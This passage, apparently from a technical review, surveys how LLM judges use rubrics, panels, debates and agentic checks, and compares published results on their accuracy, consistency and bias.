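*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses the term situational preference for a judge's tendency to apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose a user asks how to sleep better and gets three answers. A and B differ mainly in accuracy, and A is more accurate. B and C differ mainly in length, and B is shorter. C and A differ mainly in tone, and C is friendlier. A judge that decides each pair by its most obvious difference prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each verdict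 has a sensible reason, but no ranking of the answers is consistent with all three verdicts.

To test for this, the researchers had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers to it. On SAGE's hard set, instability (IPI) fell by 16.1% and order violations (TOV) by 11.0%. They conclude that judges have extreme situational preferences and that explicit rubrics substantially reduce them.

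The test compares a fixed rubric only with no rubric, so it shows that rubrics help, but not that shifting criteria caused the inconsistency. Writing a rubric also makes the judge analyze the question before it sees the answers, and gives it more specific criteria than the standard prompt's "helpfulness" or "depth". A judge that wrote a new rubric for every pair would get much of this benefit without a fixed standard.

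The sizes of the two reductions also fit the explanation poorly. Criteria that shift between pairs should mainly cause conflicts between pairs, but TOV mostly counts verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Typical values for the hard set are an IPI of 0.40 and a TOV of 6.4. With 15 pairs per question, order accounts for 6.0 of those violations and conflicts between pairs for the other 0.4. After the reported reductions, TOV is about 5.7 and order accounts for 5.0 of it, so conflicts between pairs have risen to about 0.7. The rubric seems to have made the judge less sensitive to order, but the conflicts that situational preference should produce did not decrease. The judge's criteria may also shift when the same two answers swap places, but the study's definition of situational preference does not cover that.

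### Rubrics from contrasts

*CDRRM* writes a new rubric for every pair of answers. To create training data, a large model, Qwen3-235B, starts with pairs whose better answer is known. It selects the qualities that matter for the task, such as logical consistency or safety, and assesses both answers on each. It must support each assessment with a passage from the instruction and one from the answer. The model then writes a short rubric that explains why one answer is better. A filter keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the known winner.

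A smaller model learns from 3,000 of these examples to write rubrics for new pairs of answers, without being told which answer is better. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of an untrained Qwen3-8B judge with these rubrics, with no rubric, and with rubrics from a model that learned from rubrics produced without the contrast step. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
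|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric without the contrast step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric from contrasts | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

Training the judge as well raised the average only to 87.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the rubrics. Training the rubric writer also takes little data. It reached 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000.

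In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long answer that had headings and lists but broke off mid-sentence. The rubric writer produced two rules: the summary must be complete and must not contain structural elements that nobody requested. With these rules, the judge chose the short, complete answer.

Both rules are worded generally, but each describes a fault of the losing answer. A model that preferred the long answer could have written an equally sensible rule that a summary must list the company's services in detail, and the judge would probably have followed it. A rubric written after reading both answers is therefore partly a rationale written before the verdict, and it may be as unfaithful as one written afterwards. *CDRRM* also measures accuracy rather than consistency, so it doesn't show whether writing new criteria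 for each pair leads to more contradictions.

### Fixed principles, new criteria

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, keep one text fixed and let the criteria vary. The fixed text, which they call a meta-rubric, tells the judge how to write rubrics, which criteria to prioritise and which faults it may never excuse. For each pair, the judge lists the differences between the answers and writes weighted criteria based on them. It then gives each criterion a score v from −2 (the second answer is much better) to 2 (the first is much better). A program, not the judge, combines the scores using the weights w:

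s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the first answer is slightly more accurate (weight 5, score 1), much too long (weight 2, score −2) and equal in tone (weight 1, score 0). The result is (5 − 4 + 0) / 8 = 0.125, a narrow win for the first answer.

With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method was 90.7% accurate on RewardBench 2 and 82.3% on a set of Chinese preference pairs. When the judge wrote the rubric from the question alone, the figures fell to 86.2% and 75.5%. When it saw both answers but did not list their differences first, they were 88.9% and 80.6%. Adapting the criteria to the pair made the judge more accurate, which counts against the view that changing criteria are themselves the problem. The method also runs every comparison in both orders and treats contradictory verdicts as ties, so frequent contradictions would probably have lowered these scores.

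The wording of the principles mattered about as much. Jia and colleagues started from an expert-written meta-rubric and had a model repeatedly add, delete and modify criteria. They kept the versions that agreed best with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. With the original meta-rubric and the same prompt, accuracy was only 85.4% and 74.6%. The refined principles are still ordinary text, so a person can read and correct them.

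### Can a judge tell whether an answer meets an item?

A clear rubric is of little use if the judge can't apply it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this on two kinds of work by AI agents: research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and records of coding sessions, which averaged 49,400. Each of the 2,458 cases pairs one output with one rubric item, and people had labelled whether the output met it. The measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of case:

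balanced accuracy = ½ (share of met items accepted + share of unmet items rejected)

The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding sessions, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% and 61.7% on the same tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The best judges were about as accurate as human annotators, who averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, though Peng and colleagues call the judges' remaining errors substantial.

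On a ten-item rubric, if errors are independent, an error rate of 5.3% per item would produce at least one mistake in 42% of cases, and a rate of 10.6% would produce at least one in 67%. Checking four or five items per call to save money made every judge tested less accurate on coding sessions, often by more than ten points. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that judges become more lenient when they see many rules at once.

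The judges typically erred by marking an item as met when the output met only part of it, or by adding requirements that the item did not contain. In one simplified example, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The rubric item asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions. The judge said yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, although the item asked only about the instructions.

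Smaller judges' verdicts sometimes seem not to depend on the rubric at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* kept health answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so that the correct verdict reversed too. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

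Even the numbering of a rubric's levels can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. In most cases, the scores changed by more than a judge's normal variation between runs, and every judge was affected at least somewhat. Someone who sees only the rubric wouldn't expect the numbering to make a difference.

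### Do the item scores determine the verdict?

Many judges score each item and then give an overall verdict of their own, which need not follow from the item scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely the two are related. Four judges compared answers to Arena-Hard prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for the weights β that best predict the overall verdict o from the item scores f:

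o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + ε

where ε is the part that the items leave unexplained. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The share of the variation in verdicts that the better version explains is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. Feuer and colleagues call this share schematic adherence. The item scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the figure was 52% with thinking and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with thinking and 87% to 91% without.

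*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but some of it may be legitimate. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A judge follows that instruction when it gives correctness more weight for a maths problem and style more weight for a poem, but a formula with one set of weights for all questions can't capture this. Fitting separate weights for each subject would show how much of the unexplained part comes from such adaptation, though adaptation seems unlikely to account for all of the 90%.

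*Open Rubric System* uses a program to calculate the verdict from the item scores, which removes the gap between them and lets readers check the arithmetic. The judge may still form an overall impression first and choose item scores to match. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. When scores are this closely correlated, five of them give the reader little more information than one.

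### A correct answer that earns no credit

An invented example shows how a fixed rubric can fail even when the judge applies it perfectly. A short program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n by returning n(n + 1)/2, and the task is to explain why this works. The author of the rubric has the best-known explanation in mind and gives one point for each of these statements:

1. The explanation pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on.
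2. It says that each pair adds up to n + 1.
3. It says that there are n/2 pairs.

Answer A uses induction instead. The formula gives 1 when n is 1. If the formula is right for n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for n + 1. The explanation is correct and complete, but it scores 0 out of 3.

Answer B pairs the numbers and says that each pair adds up to n + 1. It then claims that there are n pairs and that the program divides by 2 to keep the result a whole number. This explanation is wrong, but B still scores 2 out of 3. A judge that follows the checklist will wrongly prefer B in either order and on every run, and its item scores will fully explain the verdict.

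Adding more criteria to a rubric doesn't necessarily help. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, tried comparing answers with an expert's solution and turning any faults found into new criteria. These tended to require the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalising other valid solutions.

A better rubric would describe what an explanation must achieve, for example "gives a valid reason why the formula holds for every n". Answer A would then pass and answer B would fail. But the judge would have to decide what counts as a valid reason, whereas the original checklist only required it to find three statements. Its verdicts would therefore depend more on its ability and could vary more between runs.

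### Letting the judge amend the rubric

A judge that may depart from the rubric can give credit for induction, ignore an item that doesn't apply and clarify an ambiguous one. But readers can't tell from the rubric alone what standard the judge applied, and the judge may hold two answers to different standards. A biased judge can also change the rubric to favour the answer it already prefers.

One compromise is to limit what the judge may change. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write mathematical proofs, allows valid methods that the rubric does not cover. The judge must match each step of such a proof to the rubric item that serves the same logical purpose, and show how the points add up. This keeps the total and the weights fixed, and a reader can check each match.

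*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) grades each solution twice, once with a fixed list of steps and once with a flexible rubric that accepts unusual approaches, and keeps the higher score. It reports that this brings the grades closer to those of human graders. Taking the higher score protects students from a rubric that is too narrow, but it can't correct a grade that is too generous.

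More freedom doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate. Peng and colleagues used a fifth of their cases to compare their default prompt with a flexible one, which accepts equivalent wording, and a strict one, which requires criteria to be met explicitly and completely. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
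|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The flexible prompt made five of the six judges worse on coding sessions. The strict prompt greatly helped the two judges that were weakest at this task, but harmed Kimi K2.6, the strongest. A weak judge with more freedom may accept more incomplete work. But the test covers only how literally a judge reads a rubric item, not whether the judge may change the item or add another.

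Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested actual changes to rubric wording. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, applied existing rubrics to sample texts, and the researchers identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. All five judges then applied the revised rubrics to other texts. As a control, Claude rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

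Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges on SummEval's summaries from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges came no closer to the human experts, with whom their correlation changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On health conversations and chat replies, the study found no clear gain in agreement among the judges or with the experts. A likely explanation is that the rewriting settled each ambiguity in favour of one reading, and nothing ensured that the experts shared it.

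In that experiment, the rubric changed before grading began, so every answer was still graded against the same version. A judge that amends its rubric during a run, like the one Jwa and colleagues built, may grade different answers against different versions. No study cited here tests the same judge with a fixed rubric and with one it may amend, comparing both its consistency and its grading of valid but unforeseen answers.

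Keeping people in charge of changes to the rubric avoids some of these problems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal exams, recommends that the examiner write the rubric before grading and track its versions. One way it lists to handle alternative solutions is to have the judge flag any approach the rubric does not cover. In the example of the sum from 1 to n, the judge would give the induction answer 0 out of 3 and flag it as a possibly valid explanation. The examiner could then add induction to the rubric and have the judge regrade every answer.

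## How panels, debates and agentic judges reach a verdict

A developer can use several judges, let them read one another's reasons, or let a judge check things outside the text, rather than change one judge's rubric. The verdict can depend on that choice, as an invented example shows.

A user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A explains the odd and even cases well, but its code makes a common mistake. It assigns the result of an in-place sort to the list's variable, but that sort returns nothing, so the function always crashes. Answer B gives working code with no explanation. B is the better answer because A's function never returns a median. Three judges read the pair. Two prefer A for its clear explanation, and the third notices the mistake and prefers B.

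### A panel that votes without talking

In a panel, each judge sees the question and both answers but not what the other judges write. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the verdicts, and no judge can revise its verdict in response to another's objection. Here answer A wins by two votes to one, although one judge found that A's code doesn't work.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* tested such a panel, called PoLL, in 2024. The panel used three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), so that a judge's bias toward its own company's models would carry less weight. On five sets of questions, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the majority vote decided the panel's verdict. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, with the number of annotated answers in brackets.

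| Judge | Natural Questions (688) | TriviaQA (316) | HotpotQA, one search (784) | HotpotQA, several searches (595) | Bamboogle (750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 |

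The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets where the study reports both, but its members mostly did too when judging alone. The panel scored slightly below its best member on three of the five sets and never beat that member by more than 0.014. The panel is useful because it protects against picking the wrong judge. Haiku was the best member on some sets and Command R on others, while the panel always came first or second.

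The original prompt also lowered GPT-4's score. With a new prompt that included instructions not to overthink and only to match the answer to the reference, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered the panel's kappa from 0.763 to 0.699, because GPT-3.5's fell to 0.509. When each used its better prompt, the panel still led, but by 0.038 instead of the original 0.136.

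On Arena-Hard, the panel averaged its members' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often have no majority. Its ranking of nine chatbots had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's ranking. This means the panel put two more of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as human voters than GPT-4 did. One of GPT-4's mistakes was to rank another version of GPT-4 second when human voters ranked it fourth.

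A developer can adapt a panel by replacing a member or changing the voting rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses panels to check database code and accepts the code only if every judge agrees. Under that rule, the judge that noticed the slip could have blocked answer A. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores and averaged those of three models that graded independently. Each model gave reasons for its own scores, but not for the average.

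### A debate between agents with different roles

In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the judges debate with one another. All the agents in a debate run on the same model, but each has its own role description. In the default setup, two agents alternate for two turns each, and each reads what the other has said so far. In another version, the agents write at the same time, so none gains from speaking first. A third version adds a model that summarises each round for all the agents. The agents don't have to agree at the end, because the program takes a majority vote or averages their scores.

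In the median example, the speaking order could affect the verdict. If the agent that noticed the slip speaks first, the other two read its objection before giving their own judgments and may choose B. If it speaks last, the other two have already praised A and can only revise their judgments in the next turn.

Chan and colleagues tested debate between agents on 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority choice of three people. A debate between ChatGPT agents reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for a single agent, a gain of five correct verdicts. With GPT-4, debate raised accuracy from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two correct verdicts.

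Another test used 60 conversations, with six replies to each. The debate raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684, and ChatGPT's from 0.544 to 0.552. GPT-4 became better at judging how natural a reply sounds (from 0.532 to 0.630) but worse at judging its groundedness (from 0.774 to 0.722). Chan and colleagues emphasise a gain of 16.3%, but that figure compares their GPT-4 debate with *G-Eval*, which uses a different prompt. Compared with a single GPT-4 agent using the same prompt, the gain is about 4%. Yu's (2025) review of such methods, *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes the gains as roughly 10% to 16% over single-agent prompting without making this distinction.

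*ChatEval* is best known for finding that agents' roles affect accuracy. Two ChatGPT agents with the same role description were 53.8% accurate, the same as a single agent. This makes sense, because two copies of a model with the same instructions and no added randomness are unlikely to disagree. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with a fifth, and extra turns did not clearly improve it. However, the evidence for different roles rests on five questions out of 80 and one model.

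Roles also make a debate flexible, since a developer can rewrite them for each task. According to Yu's review, a method called MAJ-EVAL extracts roles from documents about the field, so a medical text might get one agent concerned with clinical accuracy and another with readability. In CourtEval, another method in the review, a grader gives a score, a critic attacks it and a defender supports the original text, but only the grader can change the score.

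### A meta-judge that reads the verdicts

A meta-judge replaces the fixed voting rule with a model. In the median example, it would read two rationales that praise A's explanation and one that reports a crash. It could choose B despite the vote, because the claim of a crash is specific and the meta-judge can check it against the code. It could also follow the majority or misjudge which rationale is sound.

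Some meta-judges only select among answers that other agents have given. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), agents debate the answer to a question, and a judge steps in only if they disagree. It scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, and the totals determine which answer leads.

Others write a new verdict. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), on judging a model's reasoning, calls this consolidation. One judge receives the original task, all the earlier verdicts, and instructions for verifying them, merging them and filling the gaps. Because this judge sees the original task, it can reject a claim that every earlier judge accepted.

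*Reasoning Jury* also describes an alternative in which the judges deliberate under a moderator that can't see the problem or the solution. The moderator decides who speaks next, points out disagreements and detects when the judges have converged. Because it can't see the solution, the moderator can't push its own opinion of it. But in the median example, it would see only that one judge reports a crash and two don't, and it couldn't check the code to find out who is right.

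A meta-judge adds flexibility because it can weigh the same judges differently from case to case. But the outcome again depends on a single model, which may have its own biases.

### An agentic judge that gathers evidence

An agentic judge could settle the median example by running both functions. You and colleagues, in their survey, call a judge agentic if its verdict draws on at least one check that obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check's findings. They write the process as

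aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is the judge's record at step t, which starts with the question and the answers. The policy π chooses an action aₜ, Ω returns its result oₜ, and u adds that result to the record. After the last step, T, the function g turns the record into the verdict ŷ.

In the example, the judge first runs A's function on the list 3, 1, 2 and gets an error. It then runs B's function on the same list and gets 2, which is correct. It tries B again on 4, 1, 3, 2 and gets 2.5, also correct, so it chooses B. A developer can prescribe these three steps in advance, or the judge can choose each one after seeing the previous result. A judge that chooses its own steps can adapt its procedure to the case more than the other designs can.

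The survey's broad definition covers *ChatEval*, whose agents reconsider their judgments after reading one another's reasons. It excludes PoLL because repeating an overall judgment and voting on it doesn't count as a check.

You et al. argue that judges need checks because the evidence for a verdict may be missing in two ways. The text may not show what happened, as when an AI agent reports that it has updated a database. Or the verdict may depend on a fact the model doesn't have, such as whether a recommended dose matches the current prescribing information. Reading the text more carefully doesn't help in either case. The crash in answer A is easier to catch, because a good programmer can spot it without running the code.

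The survey compares five agentic judges with three judges that only reason about the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-8B | Runs code while reasoning | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Combines a reward model with correctness checks | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Separate verifiers approve different aspects | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
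| VerifiAgent | Checks completeness and consistency, then picks a tool | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis-7B | Calls external tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM-7B | None, reasoning only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1-7B | None, reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM-7B | None, reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

Among the agentic judges, only TIR-Judge is competitive with the text-only judges on all three benchmarks. On RM-Bench it leads the best text-only judge by almost ten points, while the other four agentic judges score below all three text-only ones. On JudgeBench, those four score between 45% and 52%. Agentic Reward Model's RewardBench score may also be too high. Every other score in that column is the plain average of four categories, but its four categories average 85.1, which would put it behind Think-RM.

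Running code doesn't reliably help judges, even in maths. TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 91.9% on RM-Bench's maths questions, compared with 83.9% for the best text-only judge. On JudgeBench's maths questions, it scored 71.8%, compared with 83.2% for the best text-only judge.

The comparison can't isolate the value of checking, because the judges differ in many other ways. The text-only judges were trained specifically to judge, while VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification ran on Qwen3-8B, a general model. A cleaner test would run one model on the same cases with and without its tools.

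Agentic judges look far better when the evidence lies outside the final answer. Yu reports results from the system that introduced the name Agent-as-a-Judge, which assessed coding agents on 55 development tasks. It could inspect each step of the work, including whether the code compiled. In one comparison, its decisions differed from the majority view of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output.

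### Does a transcript explain the verdict?

A debate leaves a longer record than a single rationale. A reader of the debate over the median function could find the objection to A's code, see whether anyone answered it, and run the code. But the transcript explains the verdict only if the final step took the objection into account.

A fixed rule can override a judge's objection. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes three GPT-5.5 agents that check whether evidence supports a claim. One acts as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the field. After a first verdict, they read one another's arguments and may revise. The skeptic has a veto, but the program applies its rules in a fixed order and checks for a majority first. If the other two accept the claim, the skeptic's objection appears in the transcript but doesn't affect the verdict. A reader who knows the rules can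 still work out why the objection had no effect.

When a model makes the final decision, it is harder to tell what the arguments contributed. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) prompts the judge to consider the legal question independently first and to treat both sides' arguments as supplementary. This protects the judge from a persuasive but false argument, but the debate may then have little effect on the verdict. The transcript may also be incomplete. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), the debaters write private reasoning before each argument, and the judge sees only the argument.

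*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of when agents change their minds. Three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. In the cases where an agent changed its answer, the researchers made it answer after it had read the other agents' messages but before it wrote any reasoning. As a control, agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing any other agents' messages.

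With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the agent's new answer in 65.4% of changes after a debate, compared with 22.3% in the control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. The agent therefore seems to have switched before it wrote its reasons in about half to two-thirds of cases. The other agents' reasoning influenced it more than their bare answers did, so the arguments an agent reads may explain its change of mind better than the argument it writes afterwards. The questions covered knowledge, morals and safety rather than judging, but an agent in a debate between judges reads and revises in the same way.

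Disagreement in a transcript can also be mostly a matter of tone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B debate 50 opinion questions. The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when told to test the other side's position. Yet they ended with the choice they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Keeping one's view on a question of opinion is not a mistake, but a reader of such a transcript would see a lively dispute that changed few of the agents' choices.

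The last round may also leave out facts that appeared earlier. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about an ethical or news issue and tracked which ones remained in their messages. After three rounds on news issues, GPT-4.1 agents together mentioned only about 27% to 32% of the facts that mattered for the decision. Gemini 3 agents kept 62% to 65%, and Qwen 3.5 agents 70% to 72%. A summary based on the final round would omit facts that the full transcript contains.

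Poor record-keeping can make the results of a debate impossible to interpret. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of judges debated LLMBar cases for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program recorded unreadable first verdicts as votes for A and replaced unreadable later ones with the judge's previous verdict. It didn't save the original text or record when it made these substitutions, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from argument and how much from judges finally producing a readable answer.

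*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) offers a way to make transcripts more useful. In debates over scientific hypotheses, a model breaks each criticism into separate demands and labels each demand as answered, conceded, partly met or dropped. In the median example, a developer could reject a verdict for A while the report of a crash was still marked as dropped. These labels show whether an objection received a reply, but not whether the objection influenced the verdict. One could test that by deleting the objection and rerunning the final step, but none of these studies did so with judges.

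### What the designs cost, and when to stop

A panel of three makes three model calls for each pair of answers, and a meta-judge adds a fourth. *ChatEval*'s default debate takes four calls, and the skeptic, advocate and expert take six in total. An agentic judge has no fixed number of calls unless a developer sets one, and running its tools also takes time. Showing each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

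Counting calls understates how many tokens a debate uses, because each agent also reads the earlier messages. Suppose the question and answers take 1,000 tokens and each message takes 200. A panel of three reads 3,000 tokens and writes 600. Three agents that speak in turn for two rounds read 9,000 and write 1,200. Several calls to small models can still be cheaper than one call to a large model. At 2024 prices, all three members of PoLL together cost a seventh to an eighth as much as one GPT-4 Turbo judge.

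Most debates run for a fixed number of rounds, even when everyone agrees after the first. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round r, a judge gives a score sᵣ between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents agree. The program then updates a running total:

Λ = Σ log(f₁(sᵣ) / f₀(sᵣ))

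Here f₁(s) is how likely a score of s is when the agents have converged, and f₀(s) is how likely it is when they haven't. A developer estimates both from earlier debates. The debate ends when Λ leaves the range between

lower limit = log(β / (1 − α)) and upper limit = log((1 − β) / α)

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly declaring agreement and β that of wrongly declaring disagreement. If both are 5%, the limits are −2.94 and 2.94. With one of Morandi's sets of estimates, a first score of 0.60 adds about 0.9, so the debate continues. A second score of 0.75 adds about 2.9, which takes the total to 3.8 and ends the debate. If the total stays between the limits, the program stops after eight rounds anyway.

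Wald's guarantee about the two error rates assumes independent scores. Scores from successive rounds are not independent, because the agents have read one another's messages, but in Morandi's simulations this dependence raised the error rates only modestly.

Morandi also tried the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters, on 200 school maths problems and 200 multiple-choice questions. For this test, f₁ came from debates that ended in a right answer and f₀ from those that ended in a wrong one.

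| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calls | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote by three models | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Debate with the stopping rule | 97.0% | 4 | 94.2% | 32 |

On maths problems, the rule nearly always stopped the debate after one round. On multiple-choice questions, the debate ran to the limit in 99.5% of cases and used twice as many calls as the fixed debate. The agents' average agreement score was 0.95 when they were wrong and 0.93 when they were right, so the score was no help in deciding when to stop. A developer could have discovered this from the estimates before running the debates. The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, so a single vote by three models was the best value on both sets. Morandi tested the rule on judging only in simulation, so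 it isn't clear whether debates between judges would stop early, as on maths problems, or run to the limit, as on multiple-choice questions.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* describes simpler rules, such as stopping as soon as one option has a majority. In the median example, that rule would end the debate after the first round with two votes for A, before another judge had replied to the one that found the crash.

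## What discussion does to bias, consistency and agreement with people

Judges that discuss a case usually agree more afterwards. This helps if they move towards the right verdict, but they can also settle on a shared bias or follow the most persuasive judge. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only by comparing the verdicts after discussion with those the same judges reach alone.

### A judge and its critic

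Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, made this comparison with pairs of agents. One model, the judge, scores both answers and gives its reasons. A second, the critic, criticises this judgment and gives its own scores. The judge then keeps or revises its scores, and its final scores decide the verdict. The debates ran for three rounds each and covered 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set in which people had chosen the better answer.

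The researchers tested four biases by changing the prompt for both agents and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers, lengthened the second answer, added a statement that most people prefer one answer, or had the agents work through the task themselves before judging. Testing nine pairings of judge and critic on four biases and two datasets gave 72 comparisons. In all 72, the judge was less consistent after one round of debate than on its own.

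The table shows how often the verdict on MT-Bench pairs stayed the same when the answers switched places. In the last two rows, the critic is a version of Qwen1.5-32B without position bias.

| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
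| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen without position bias | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen without position bias | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies biases, but their prompt encourages the critic to disagree with the judge. The critic therefore objects to good verdicts as well as bad ones, and a judge that sometimes accepts these objections will change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the answers. The consistency rate also doesn't subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the same debate were run twice.

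The results of the four tests look more like general instability than stronger bias. Averaged over the nine pairings on MT-Bench, consistency fell most, by 10.5 percentage points, when the only change was that the agents reasoned about the task first, which favours neither answer. Consistency fell least, by 4.0 points, when the prompt included a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.

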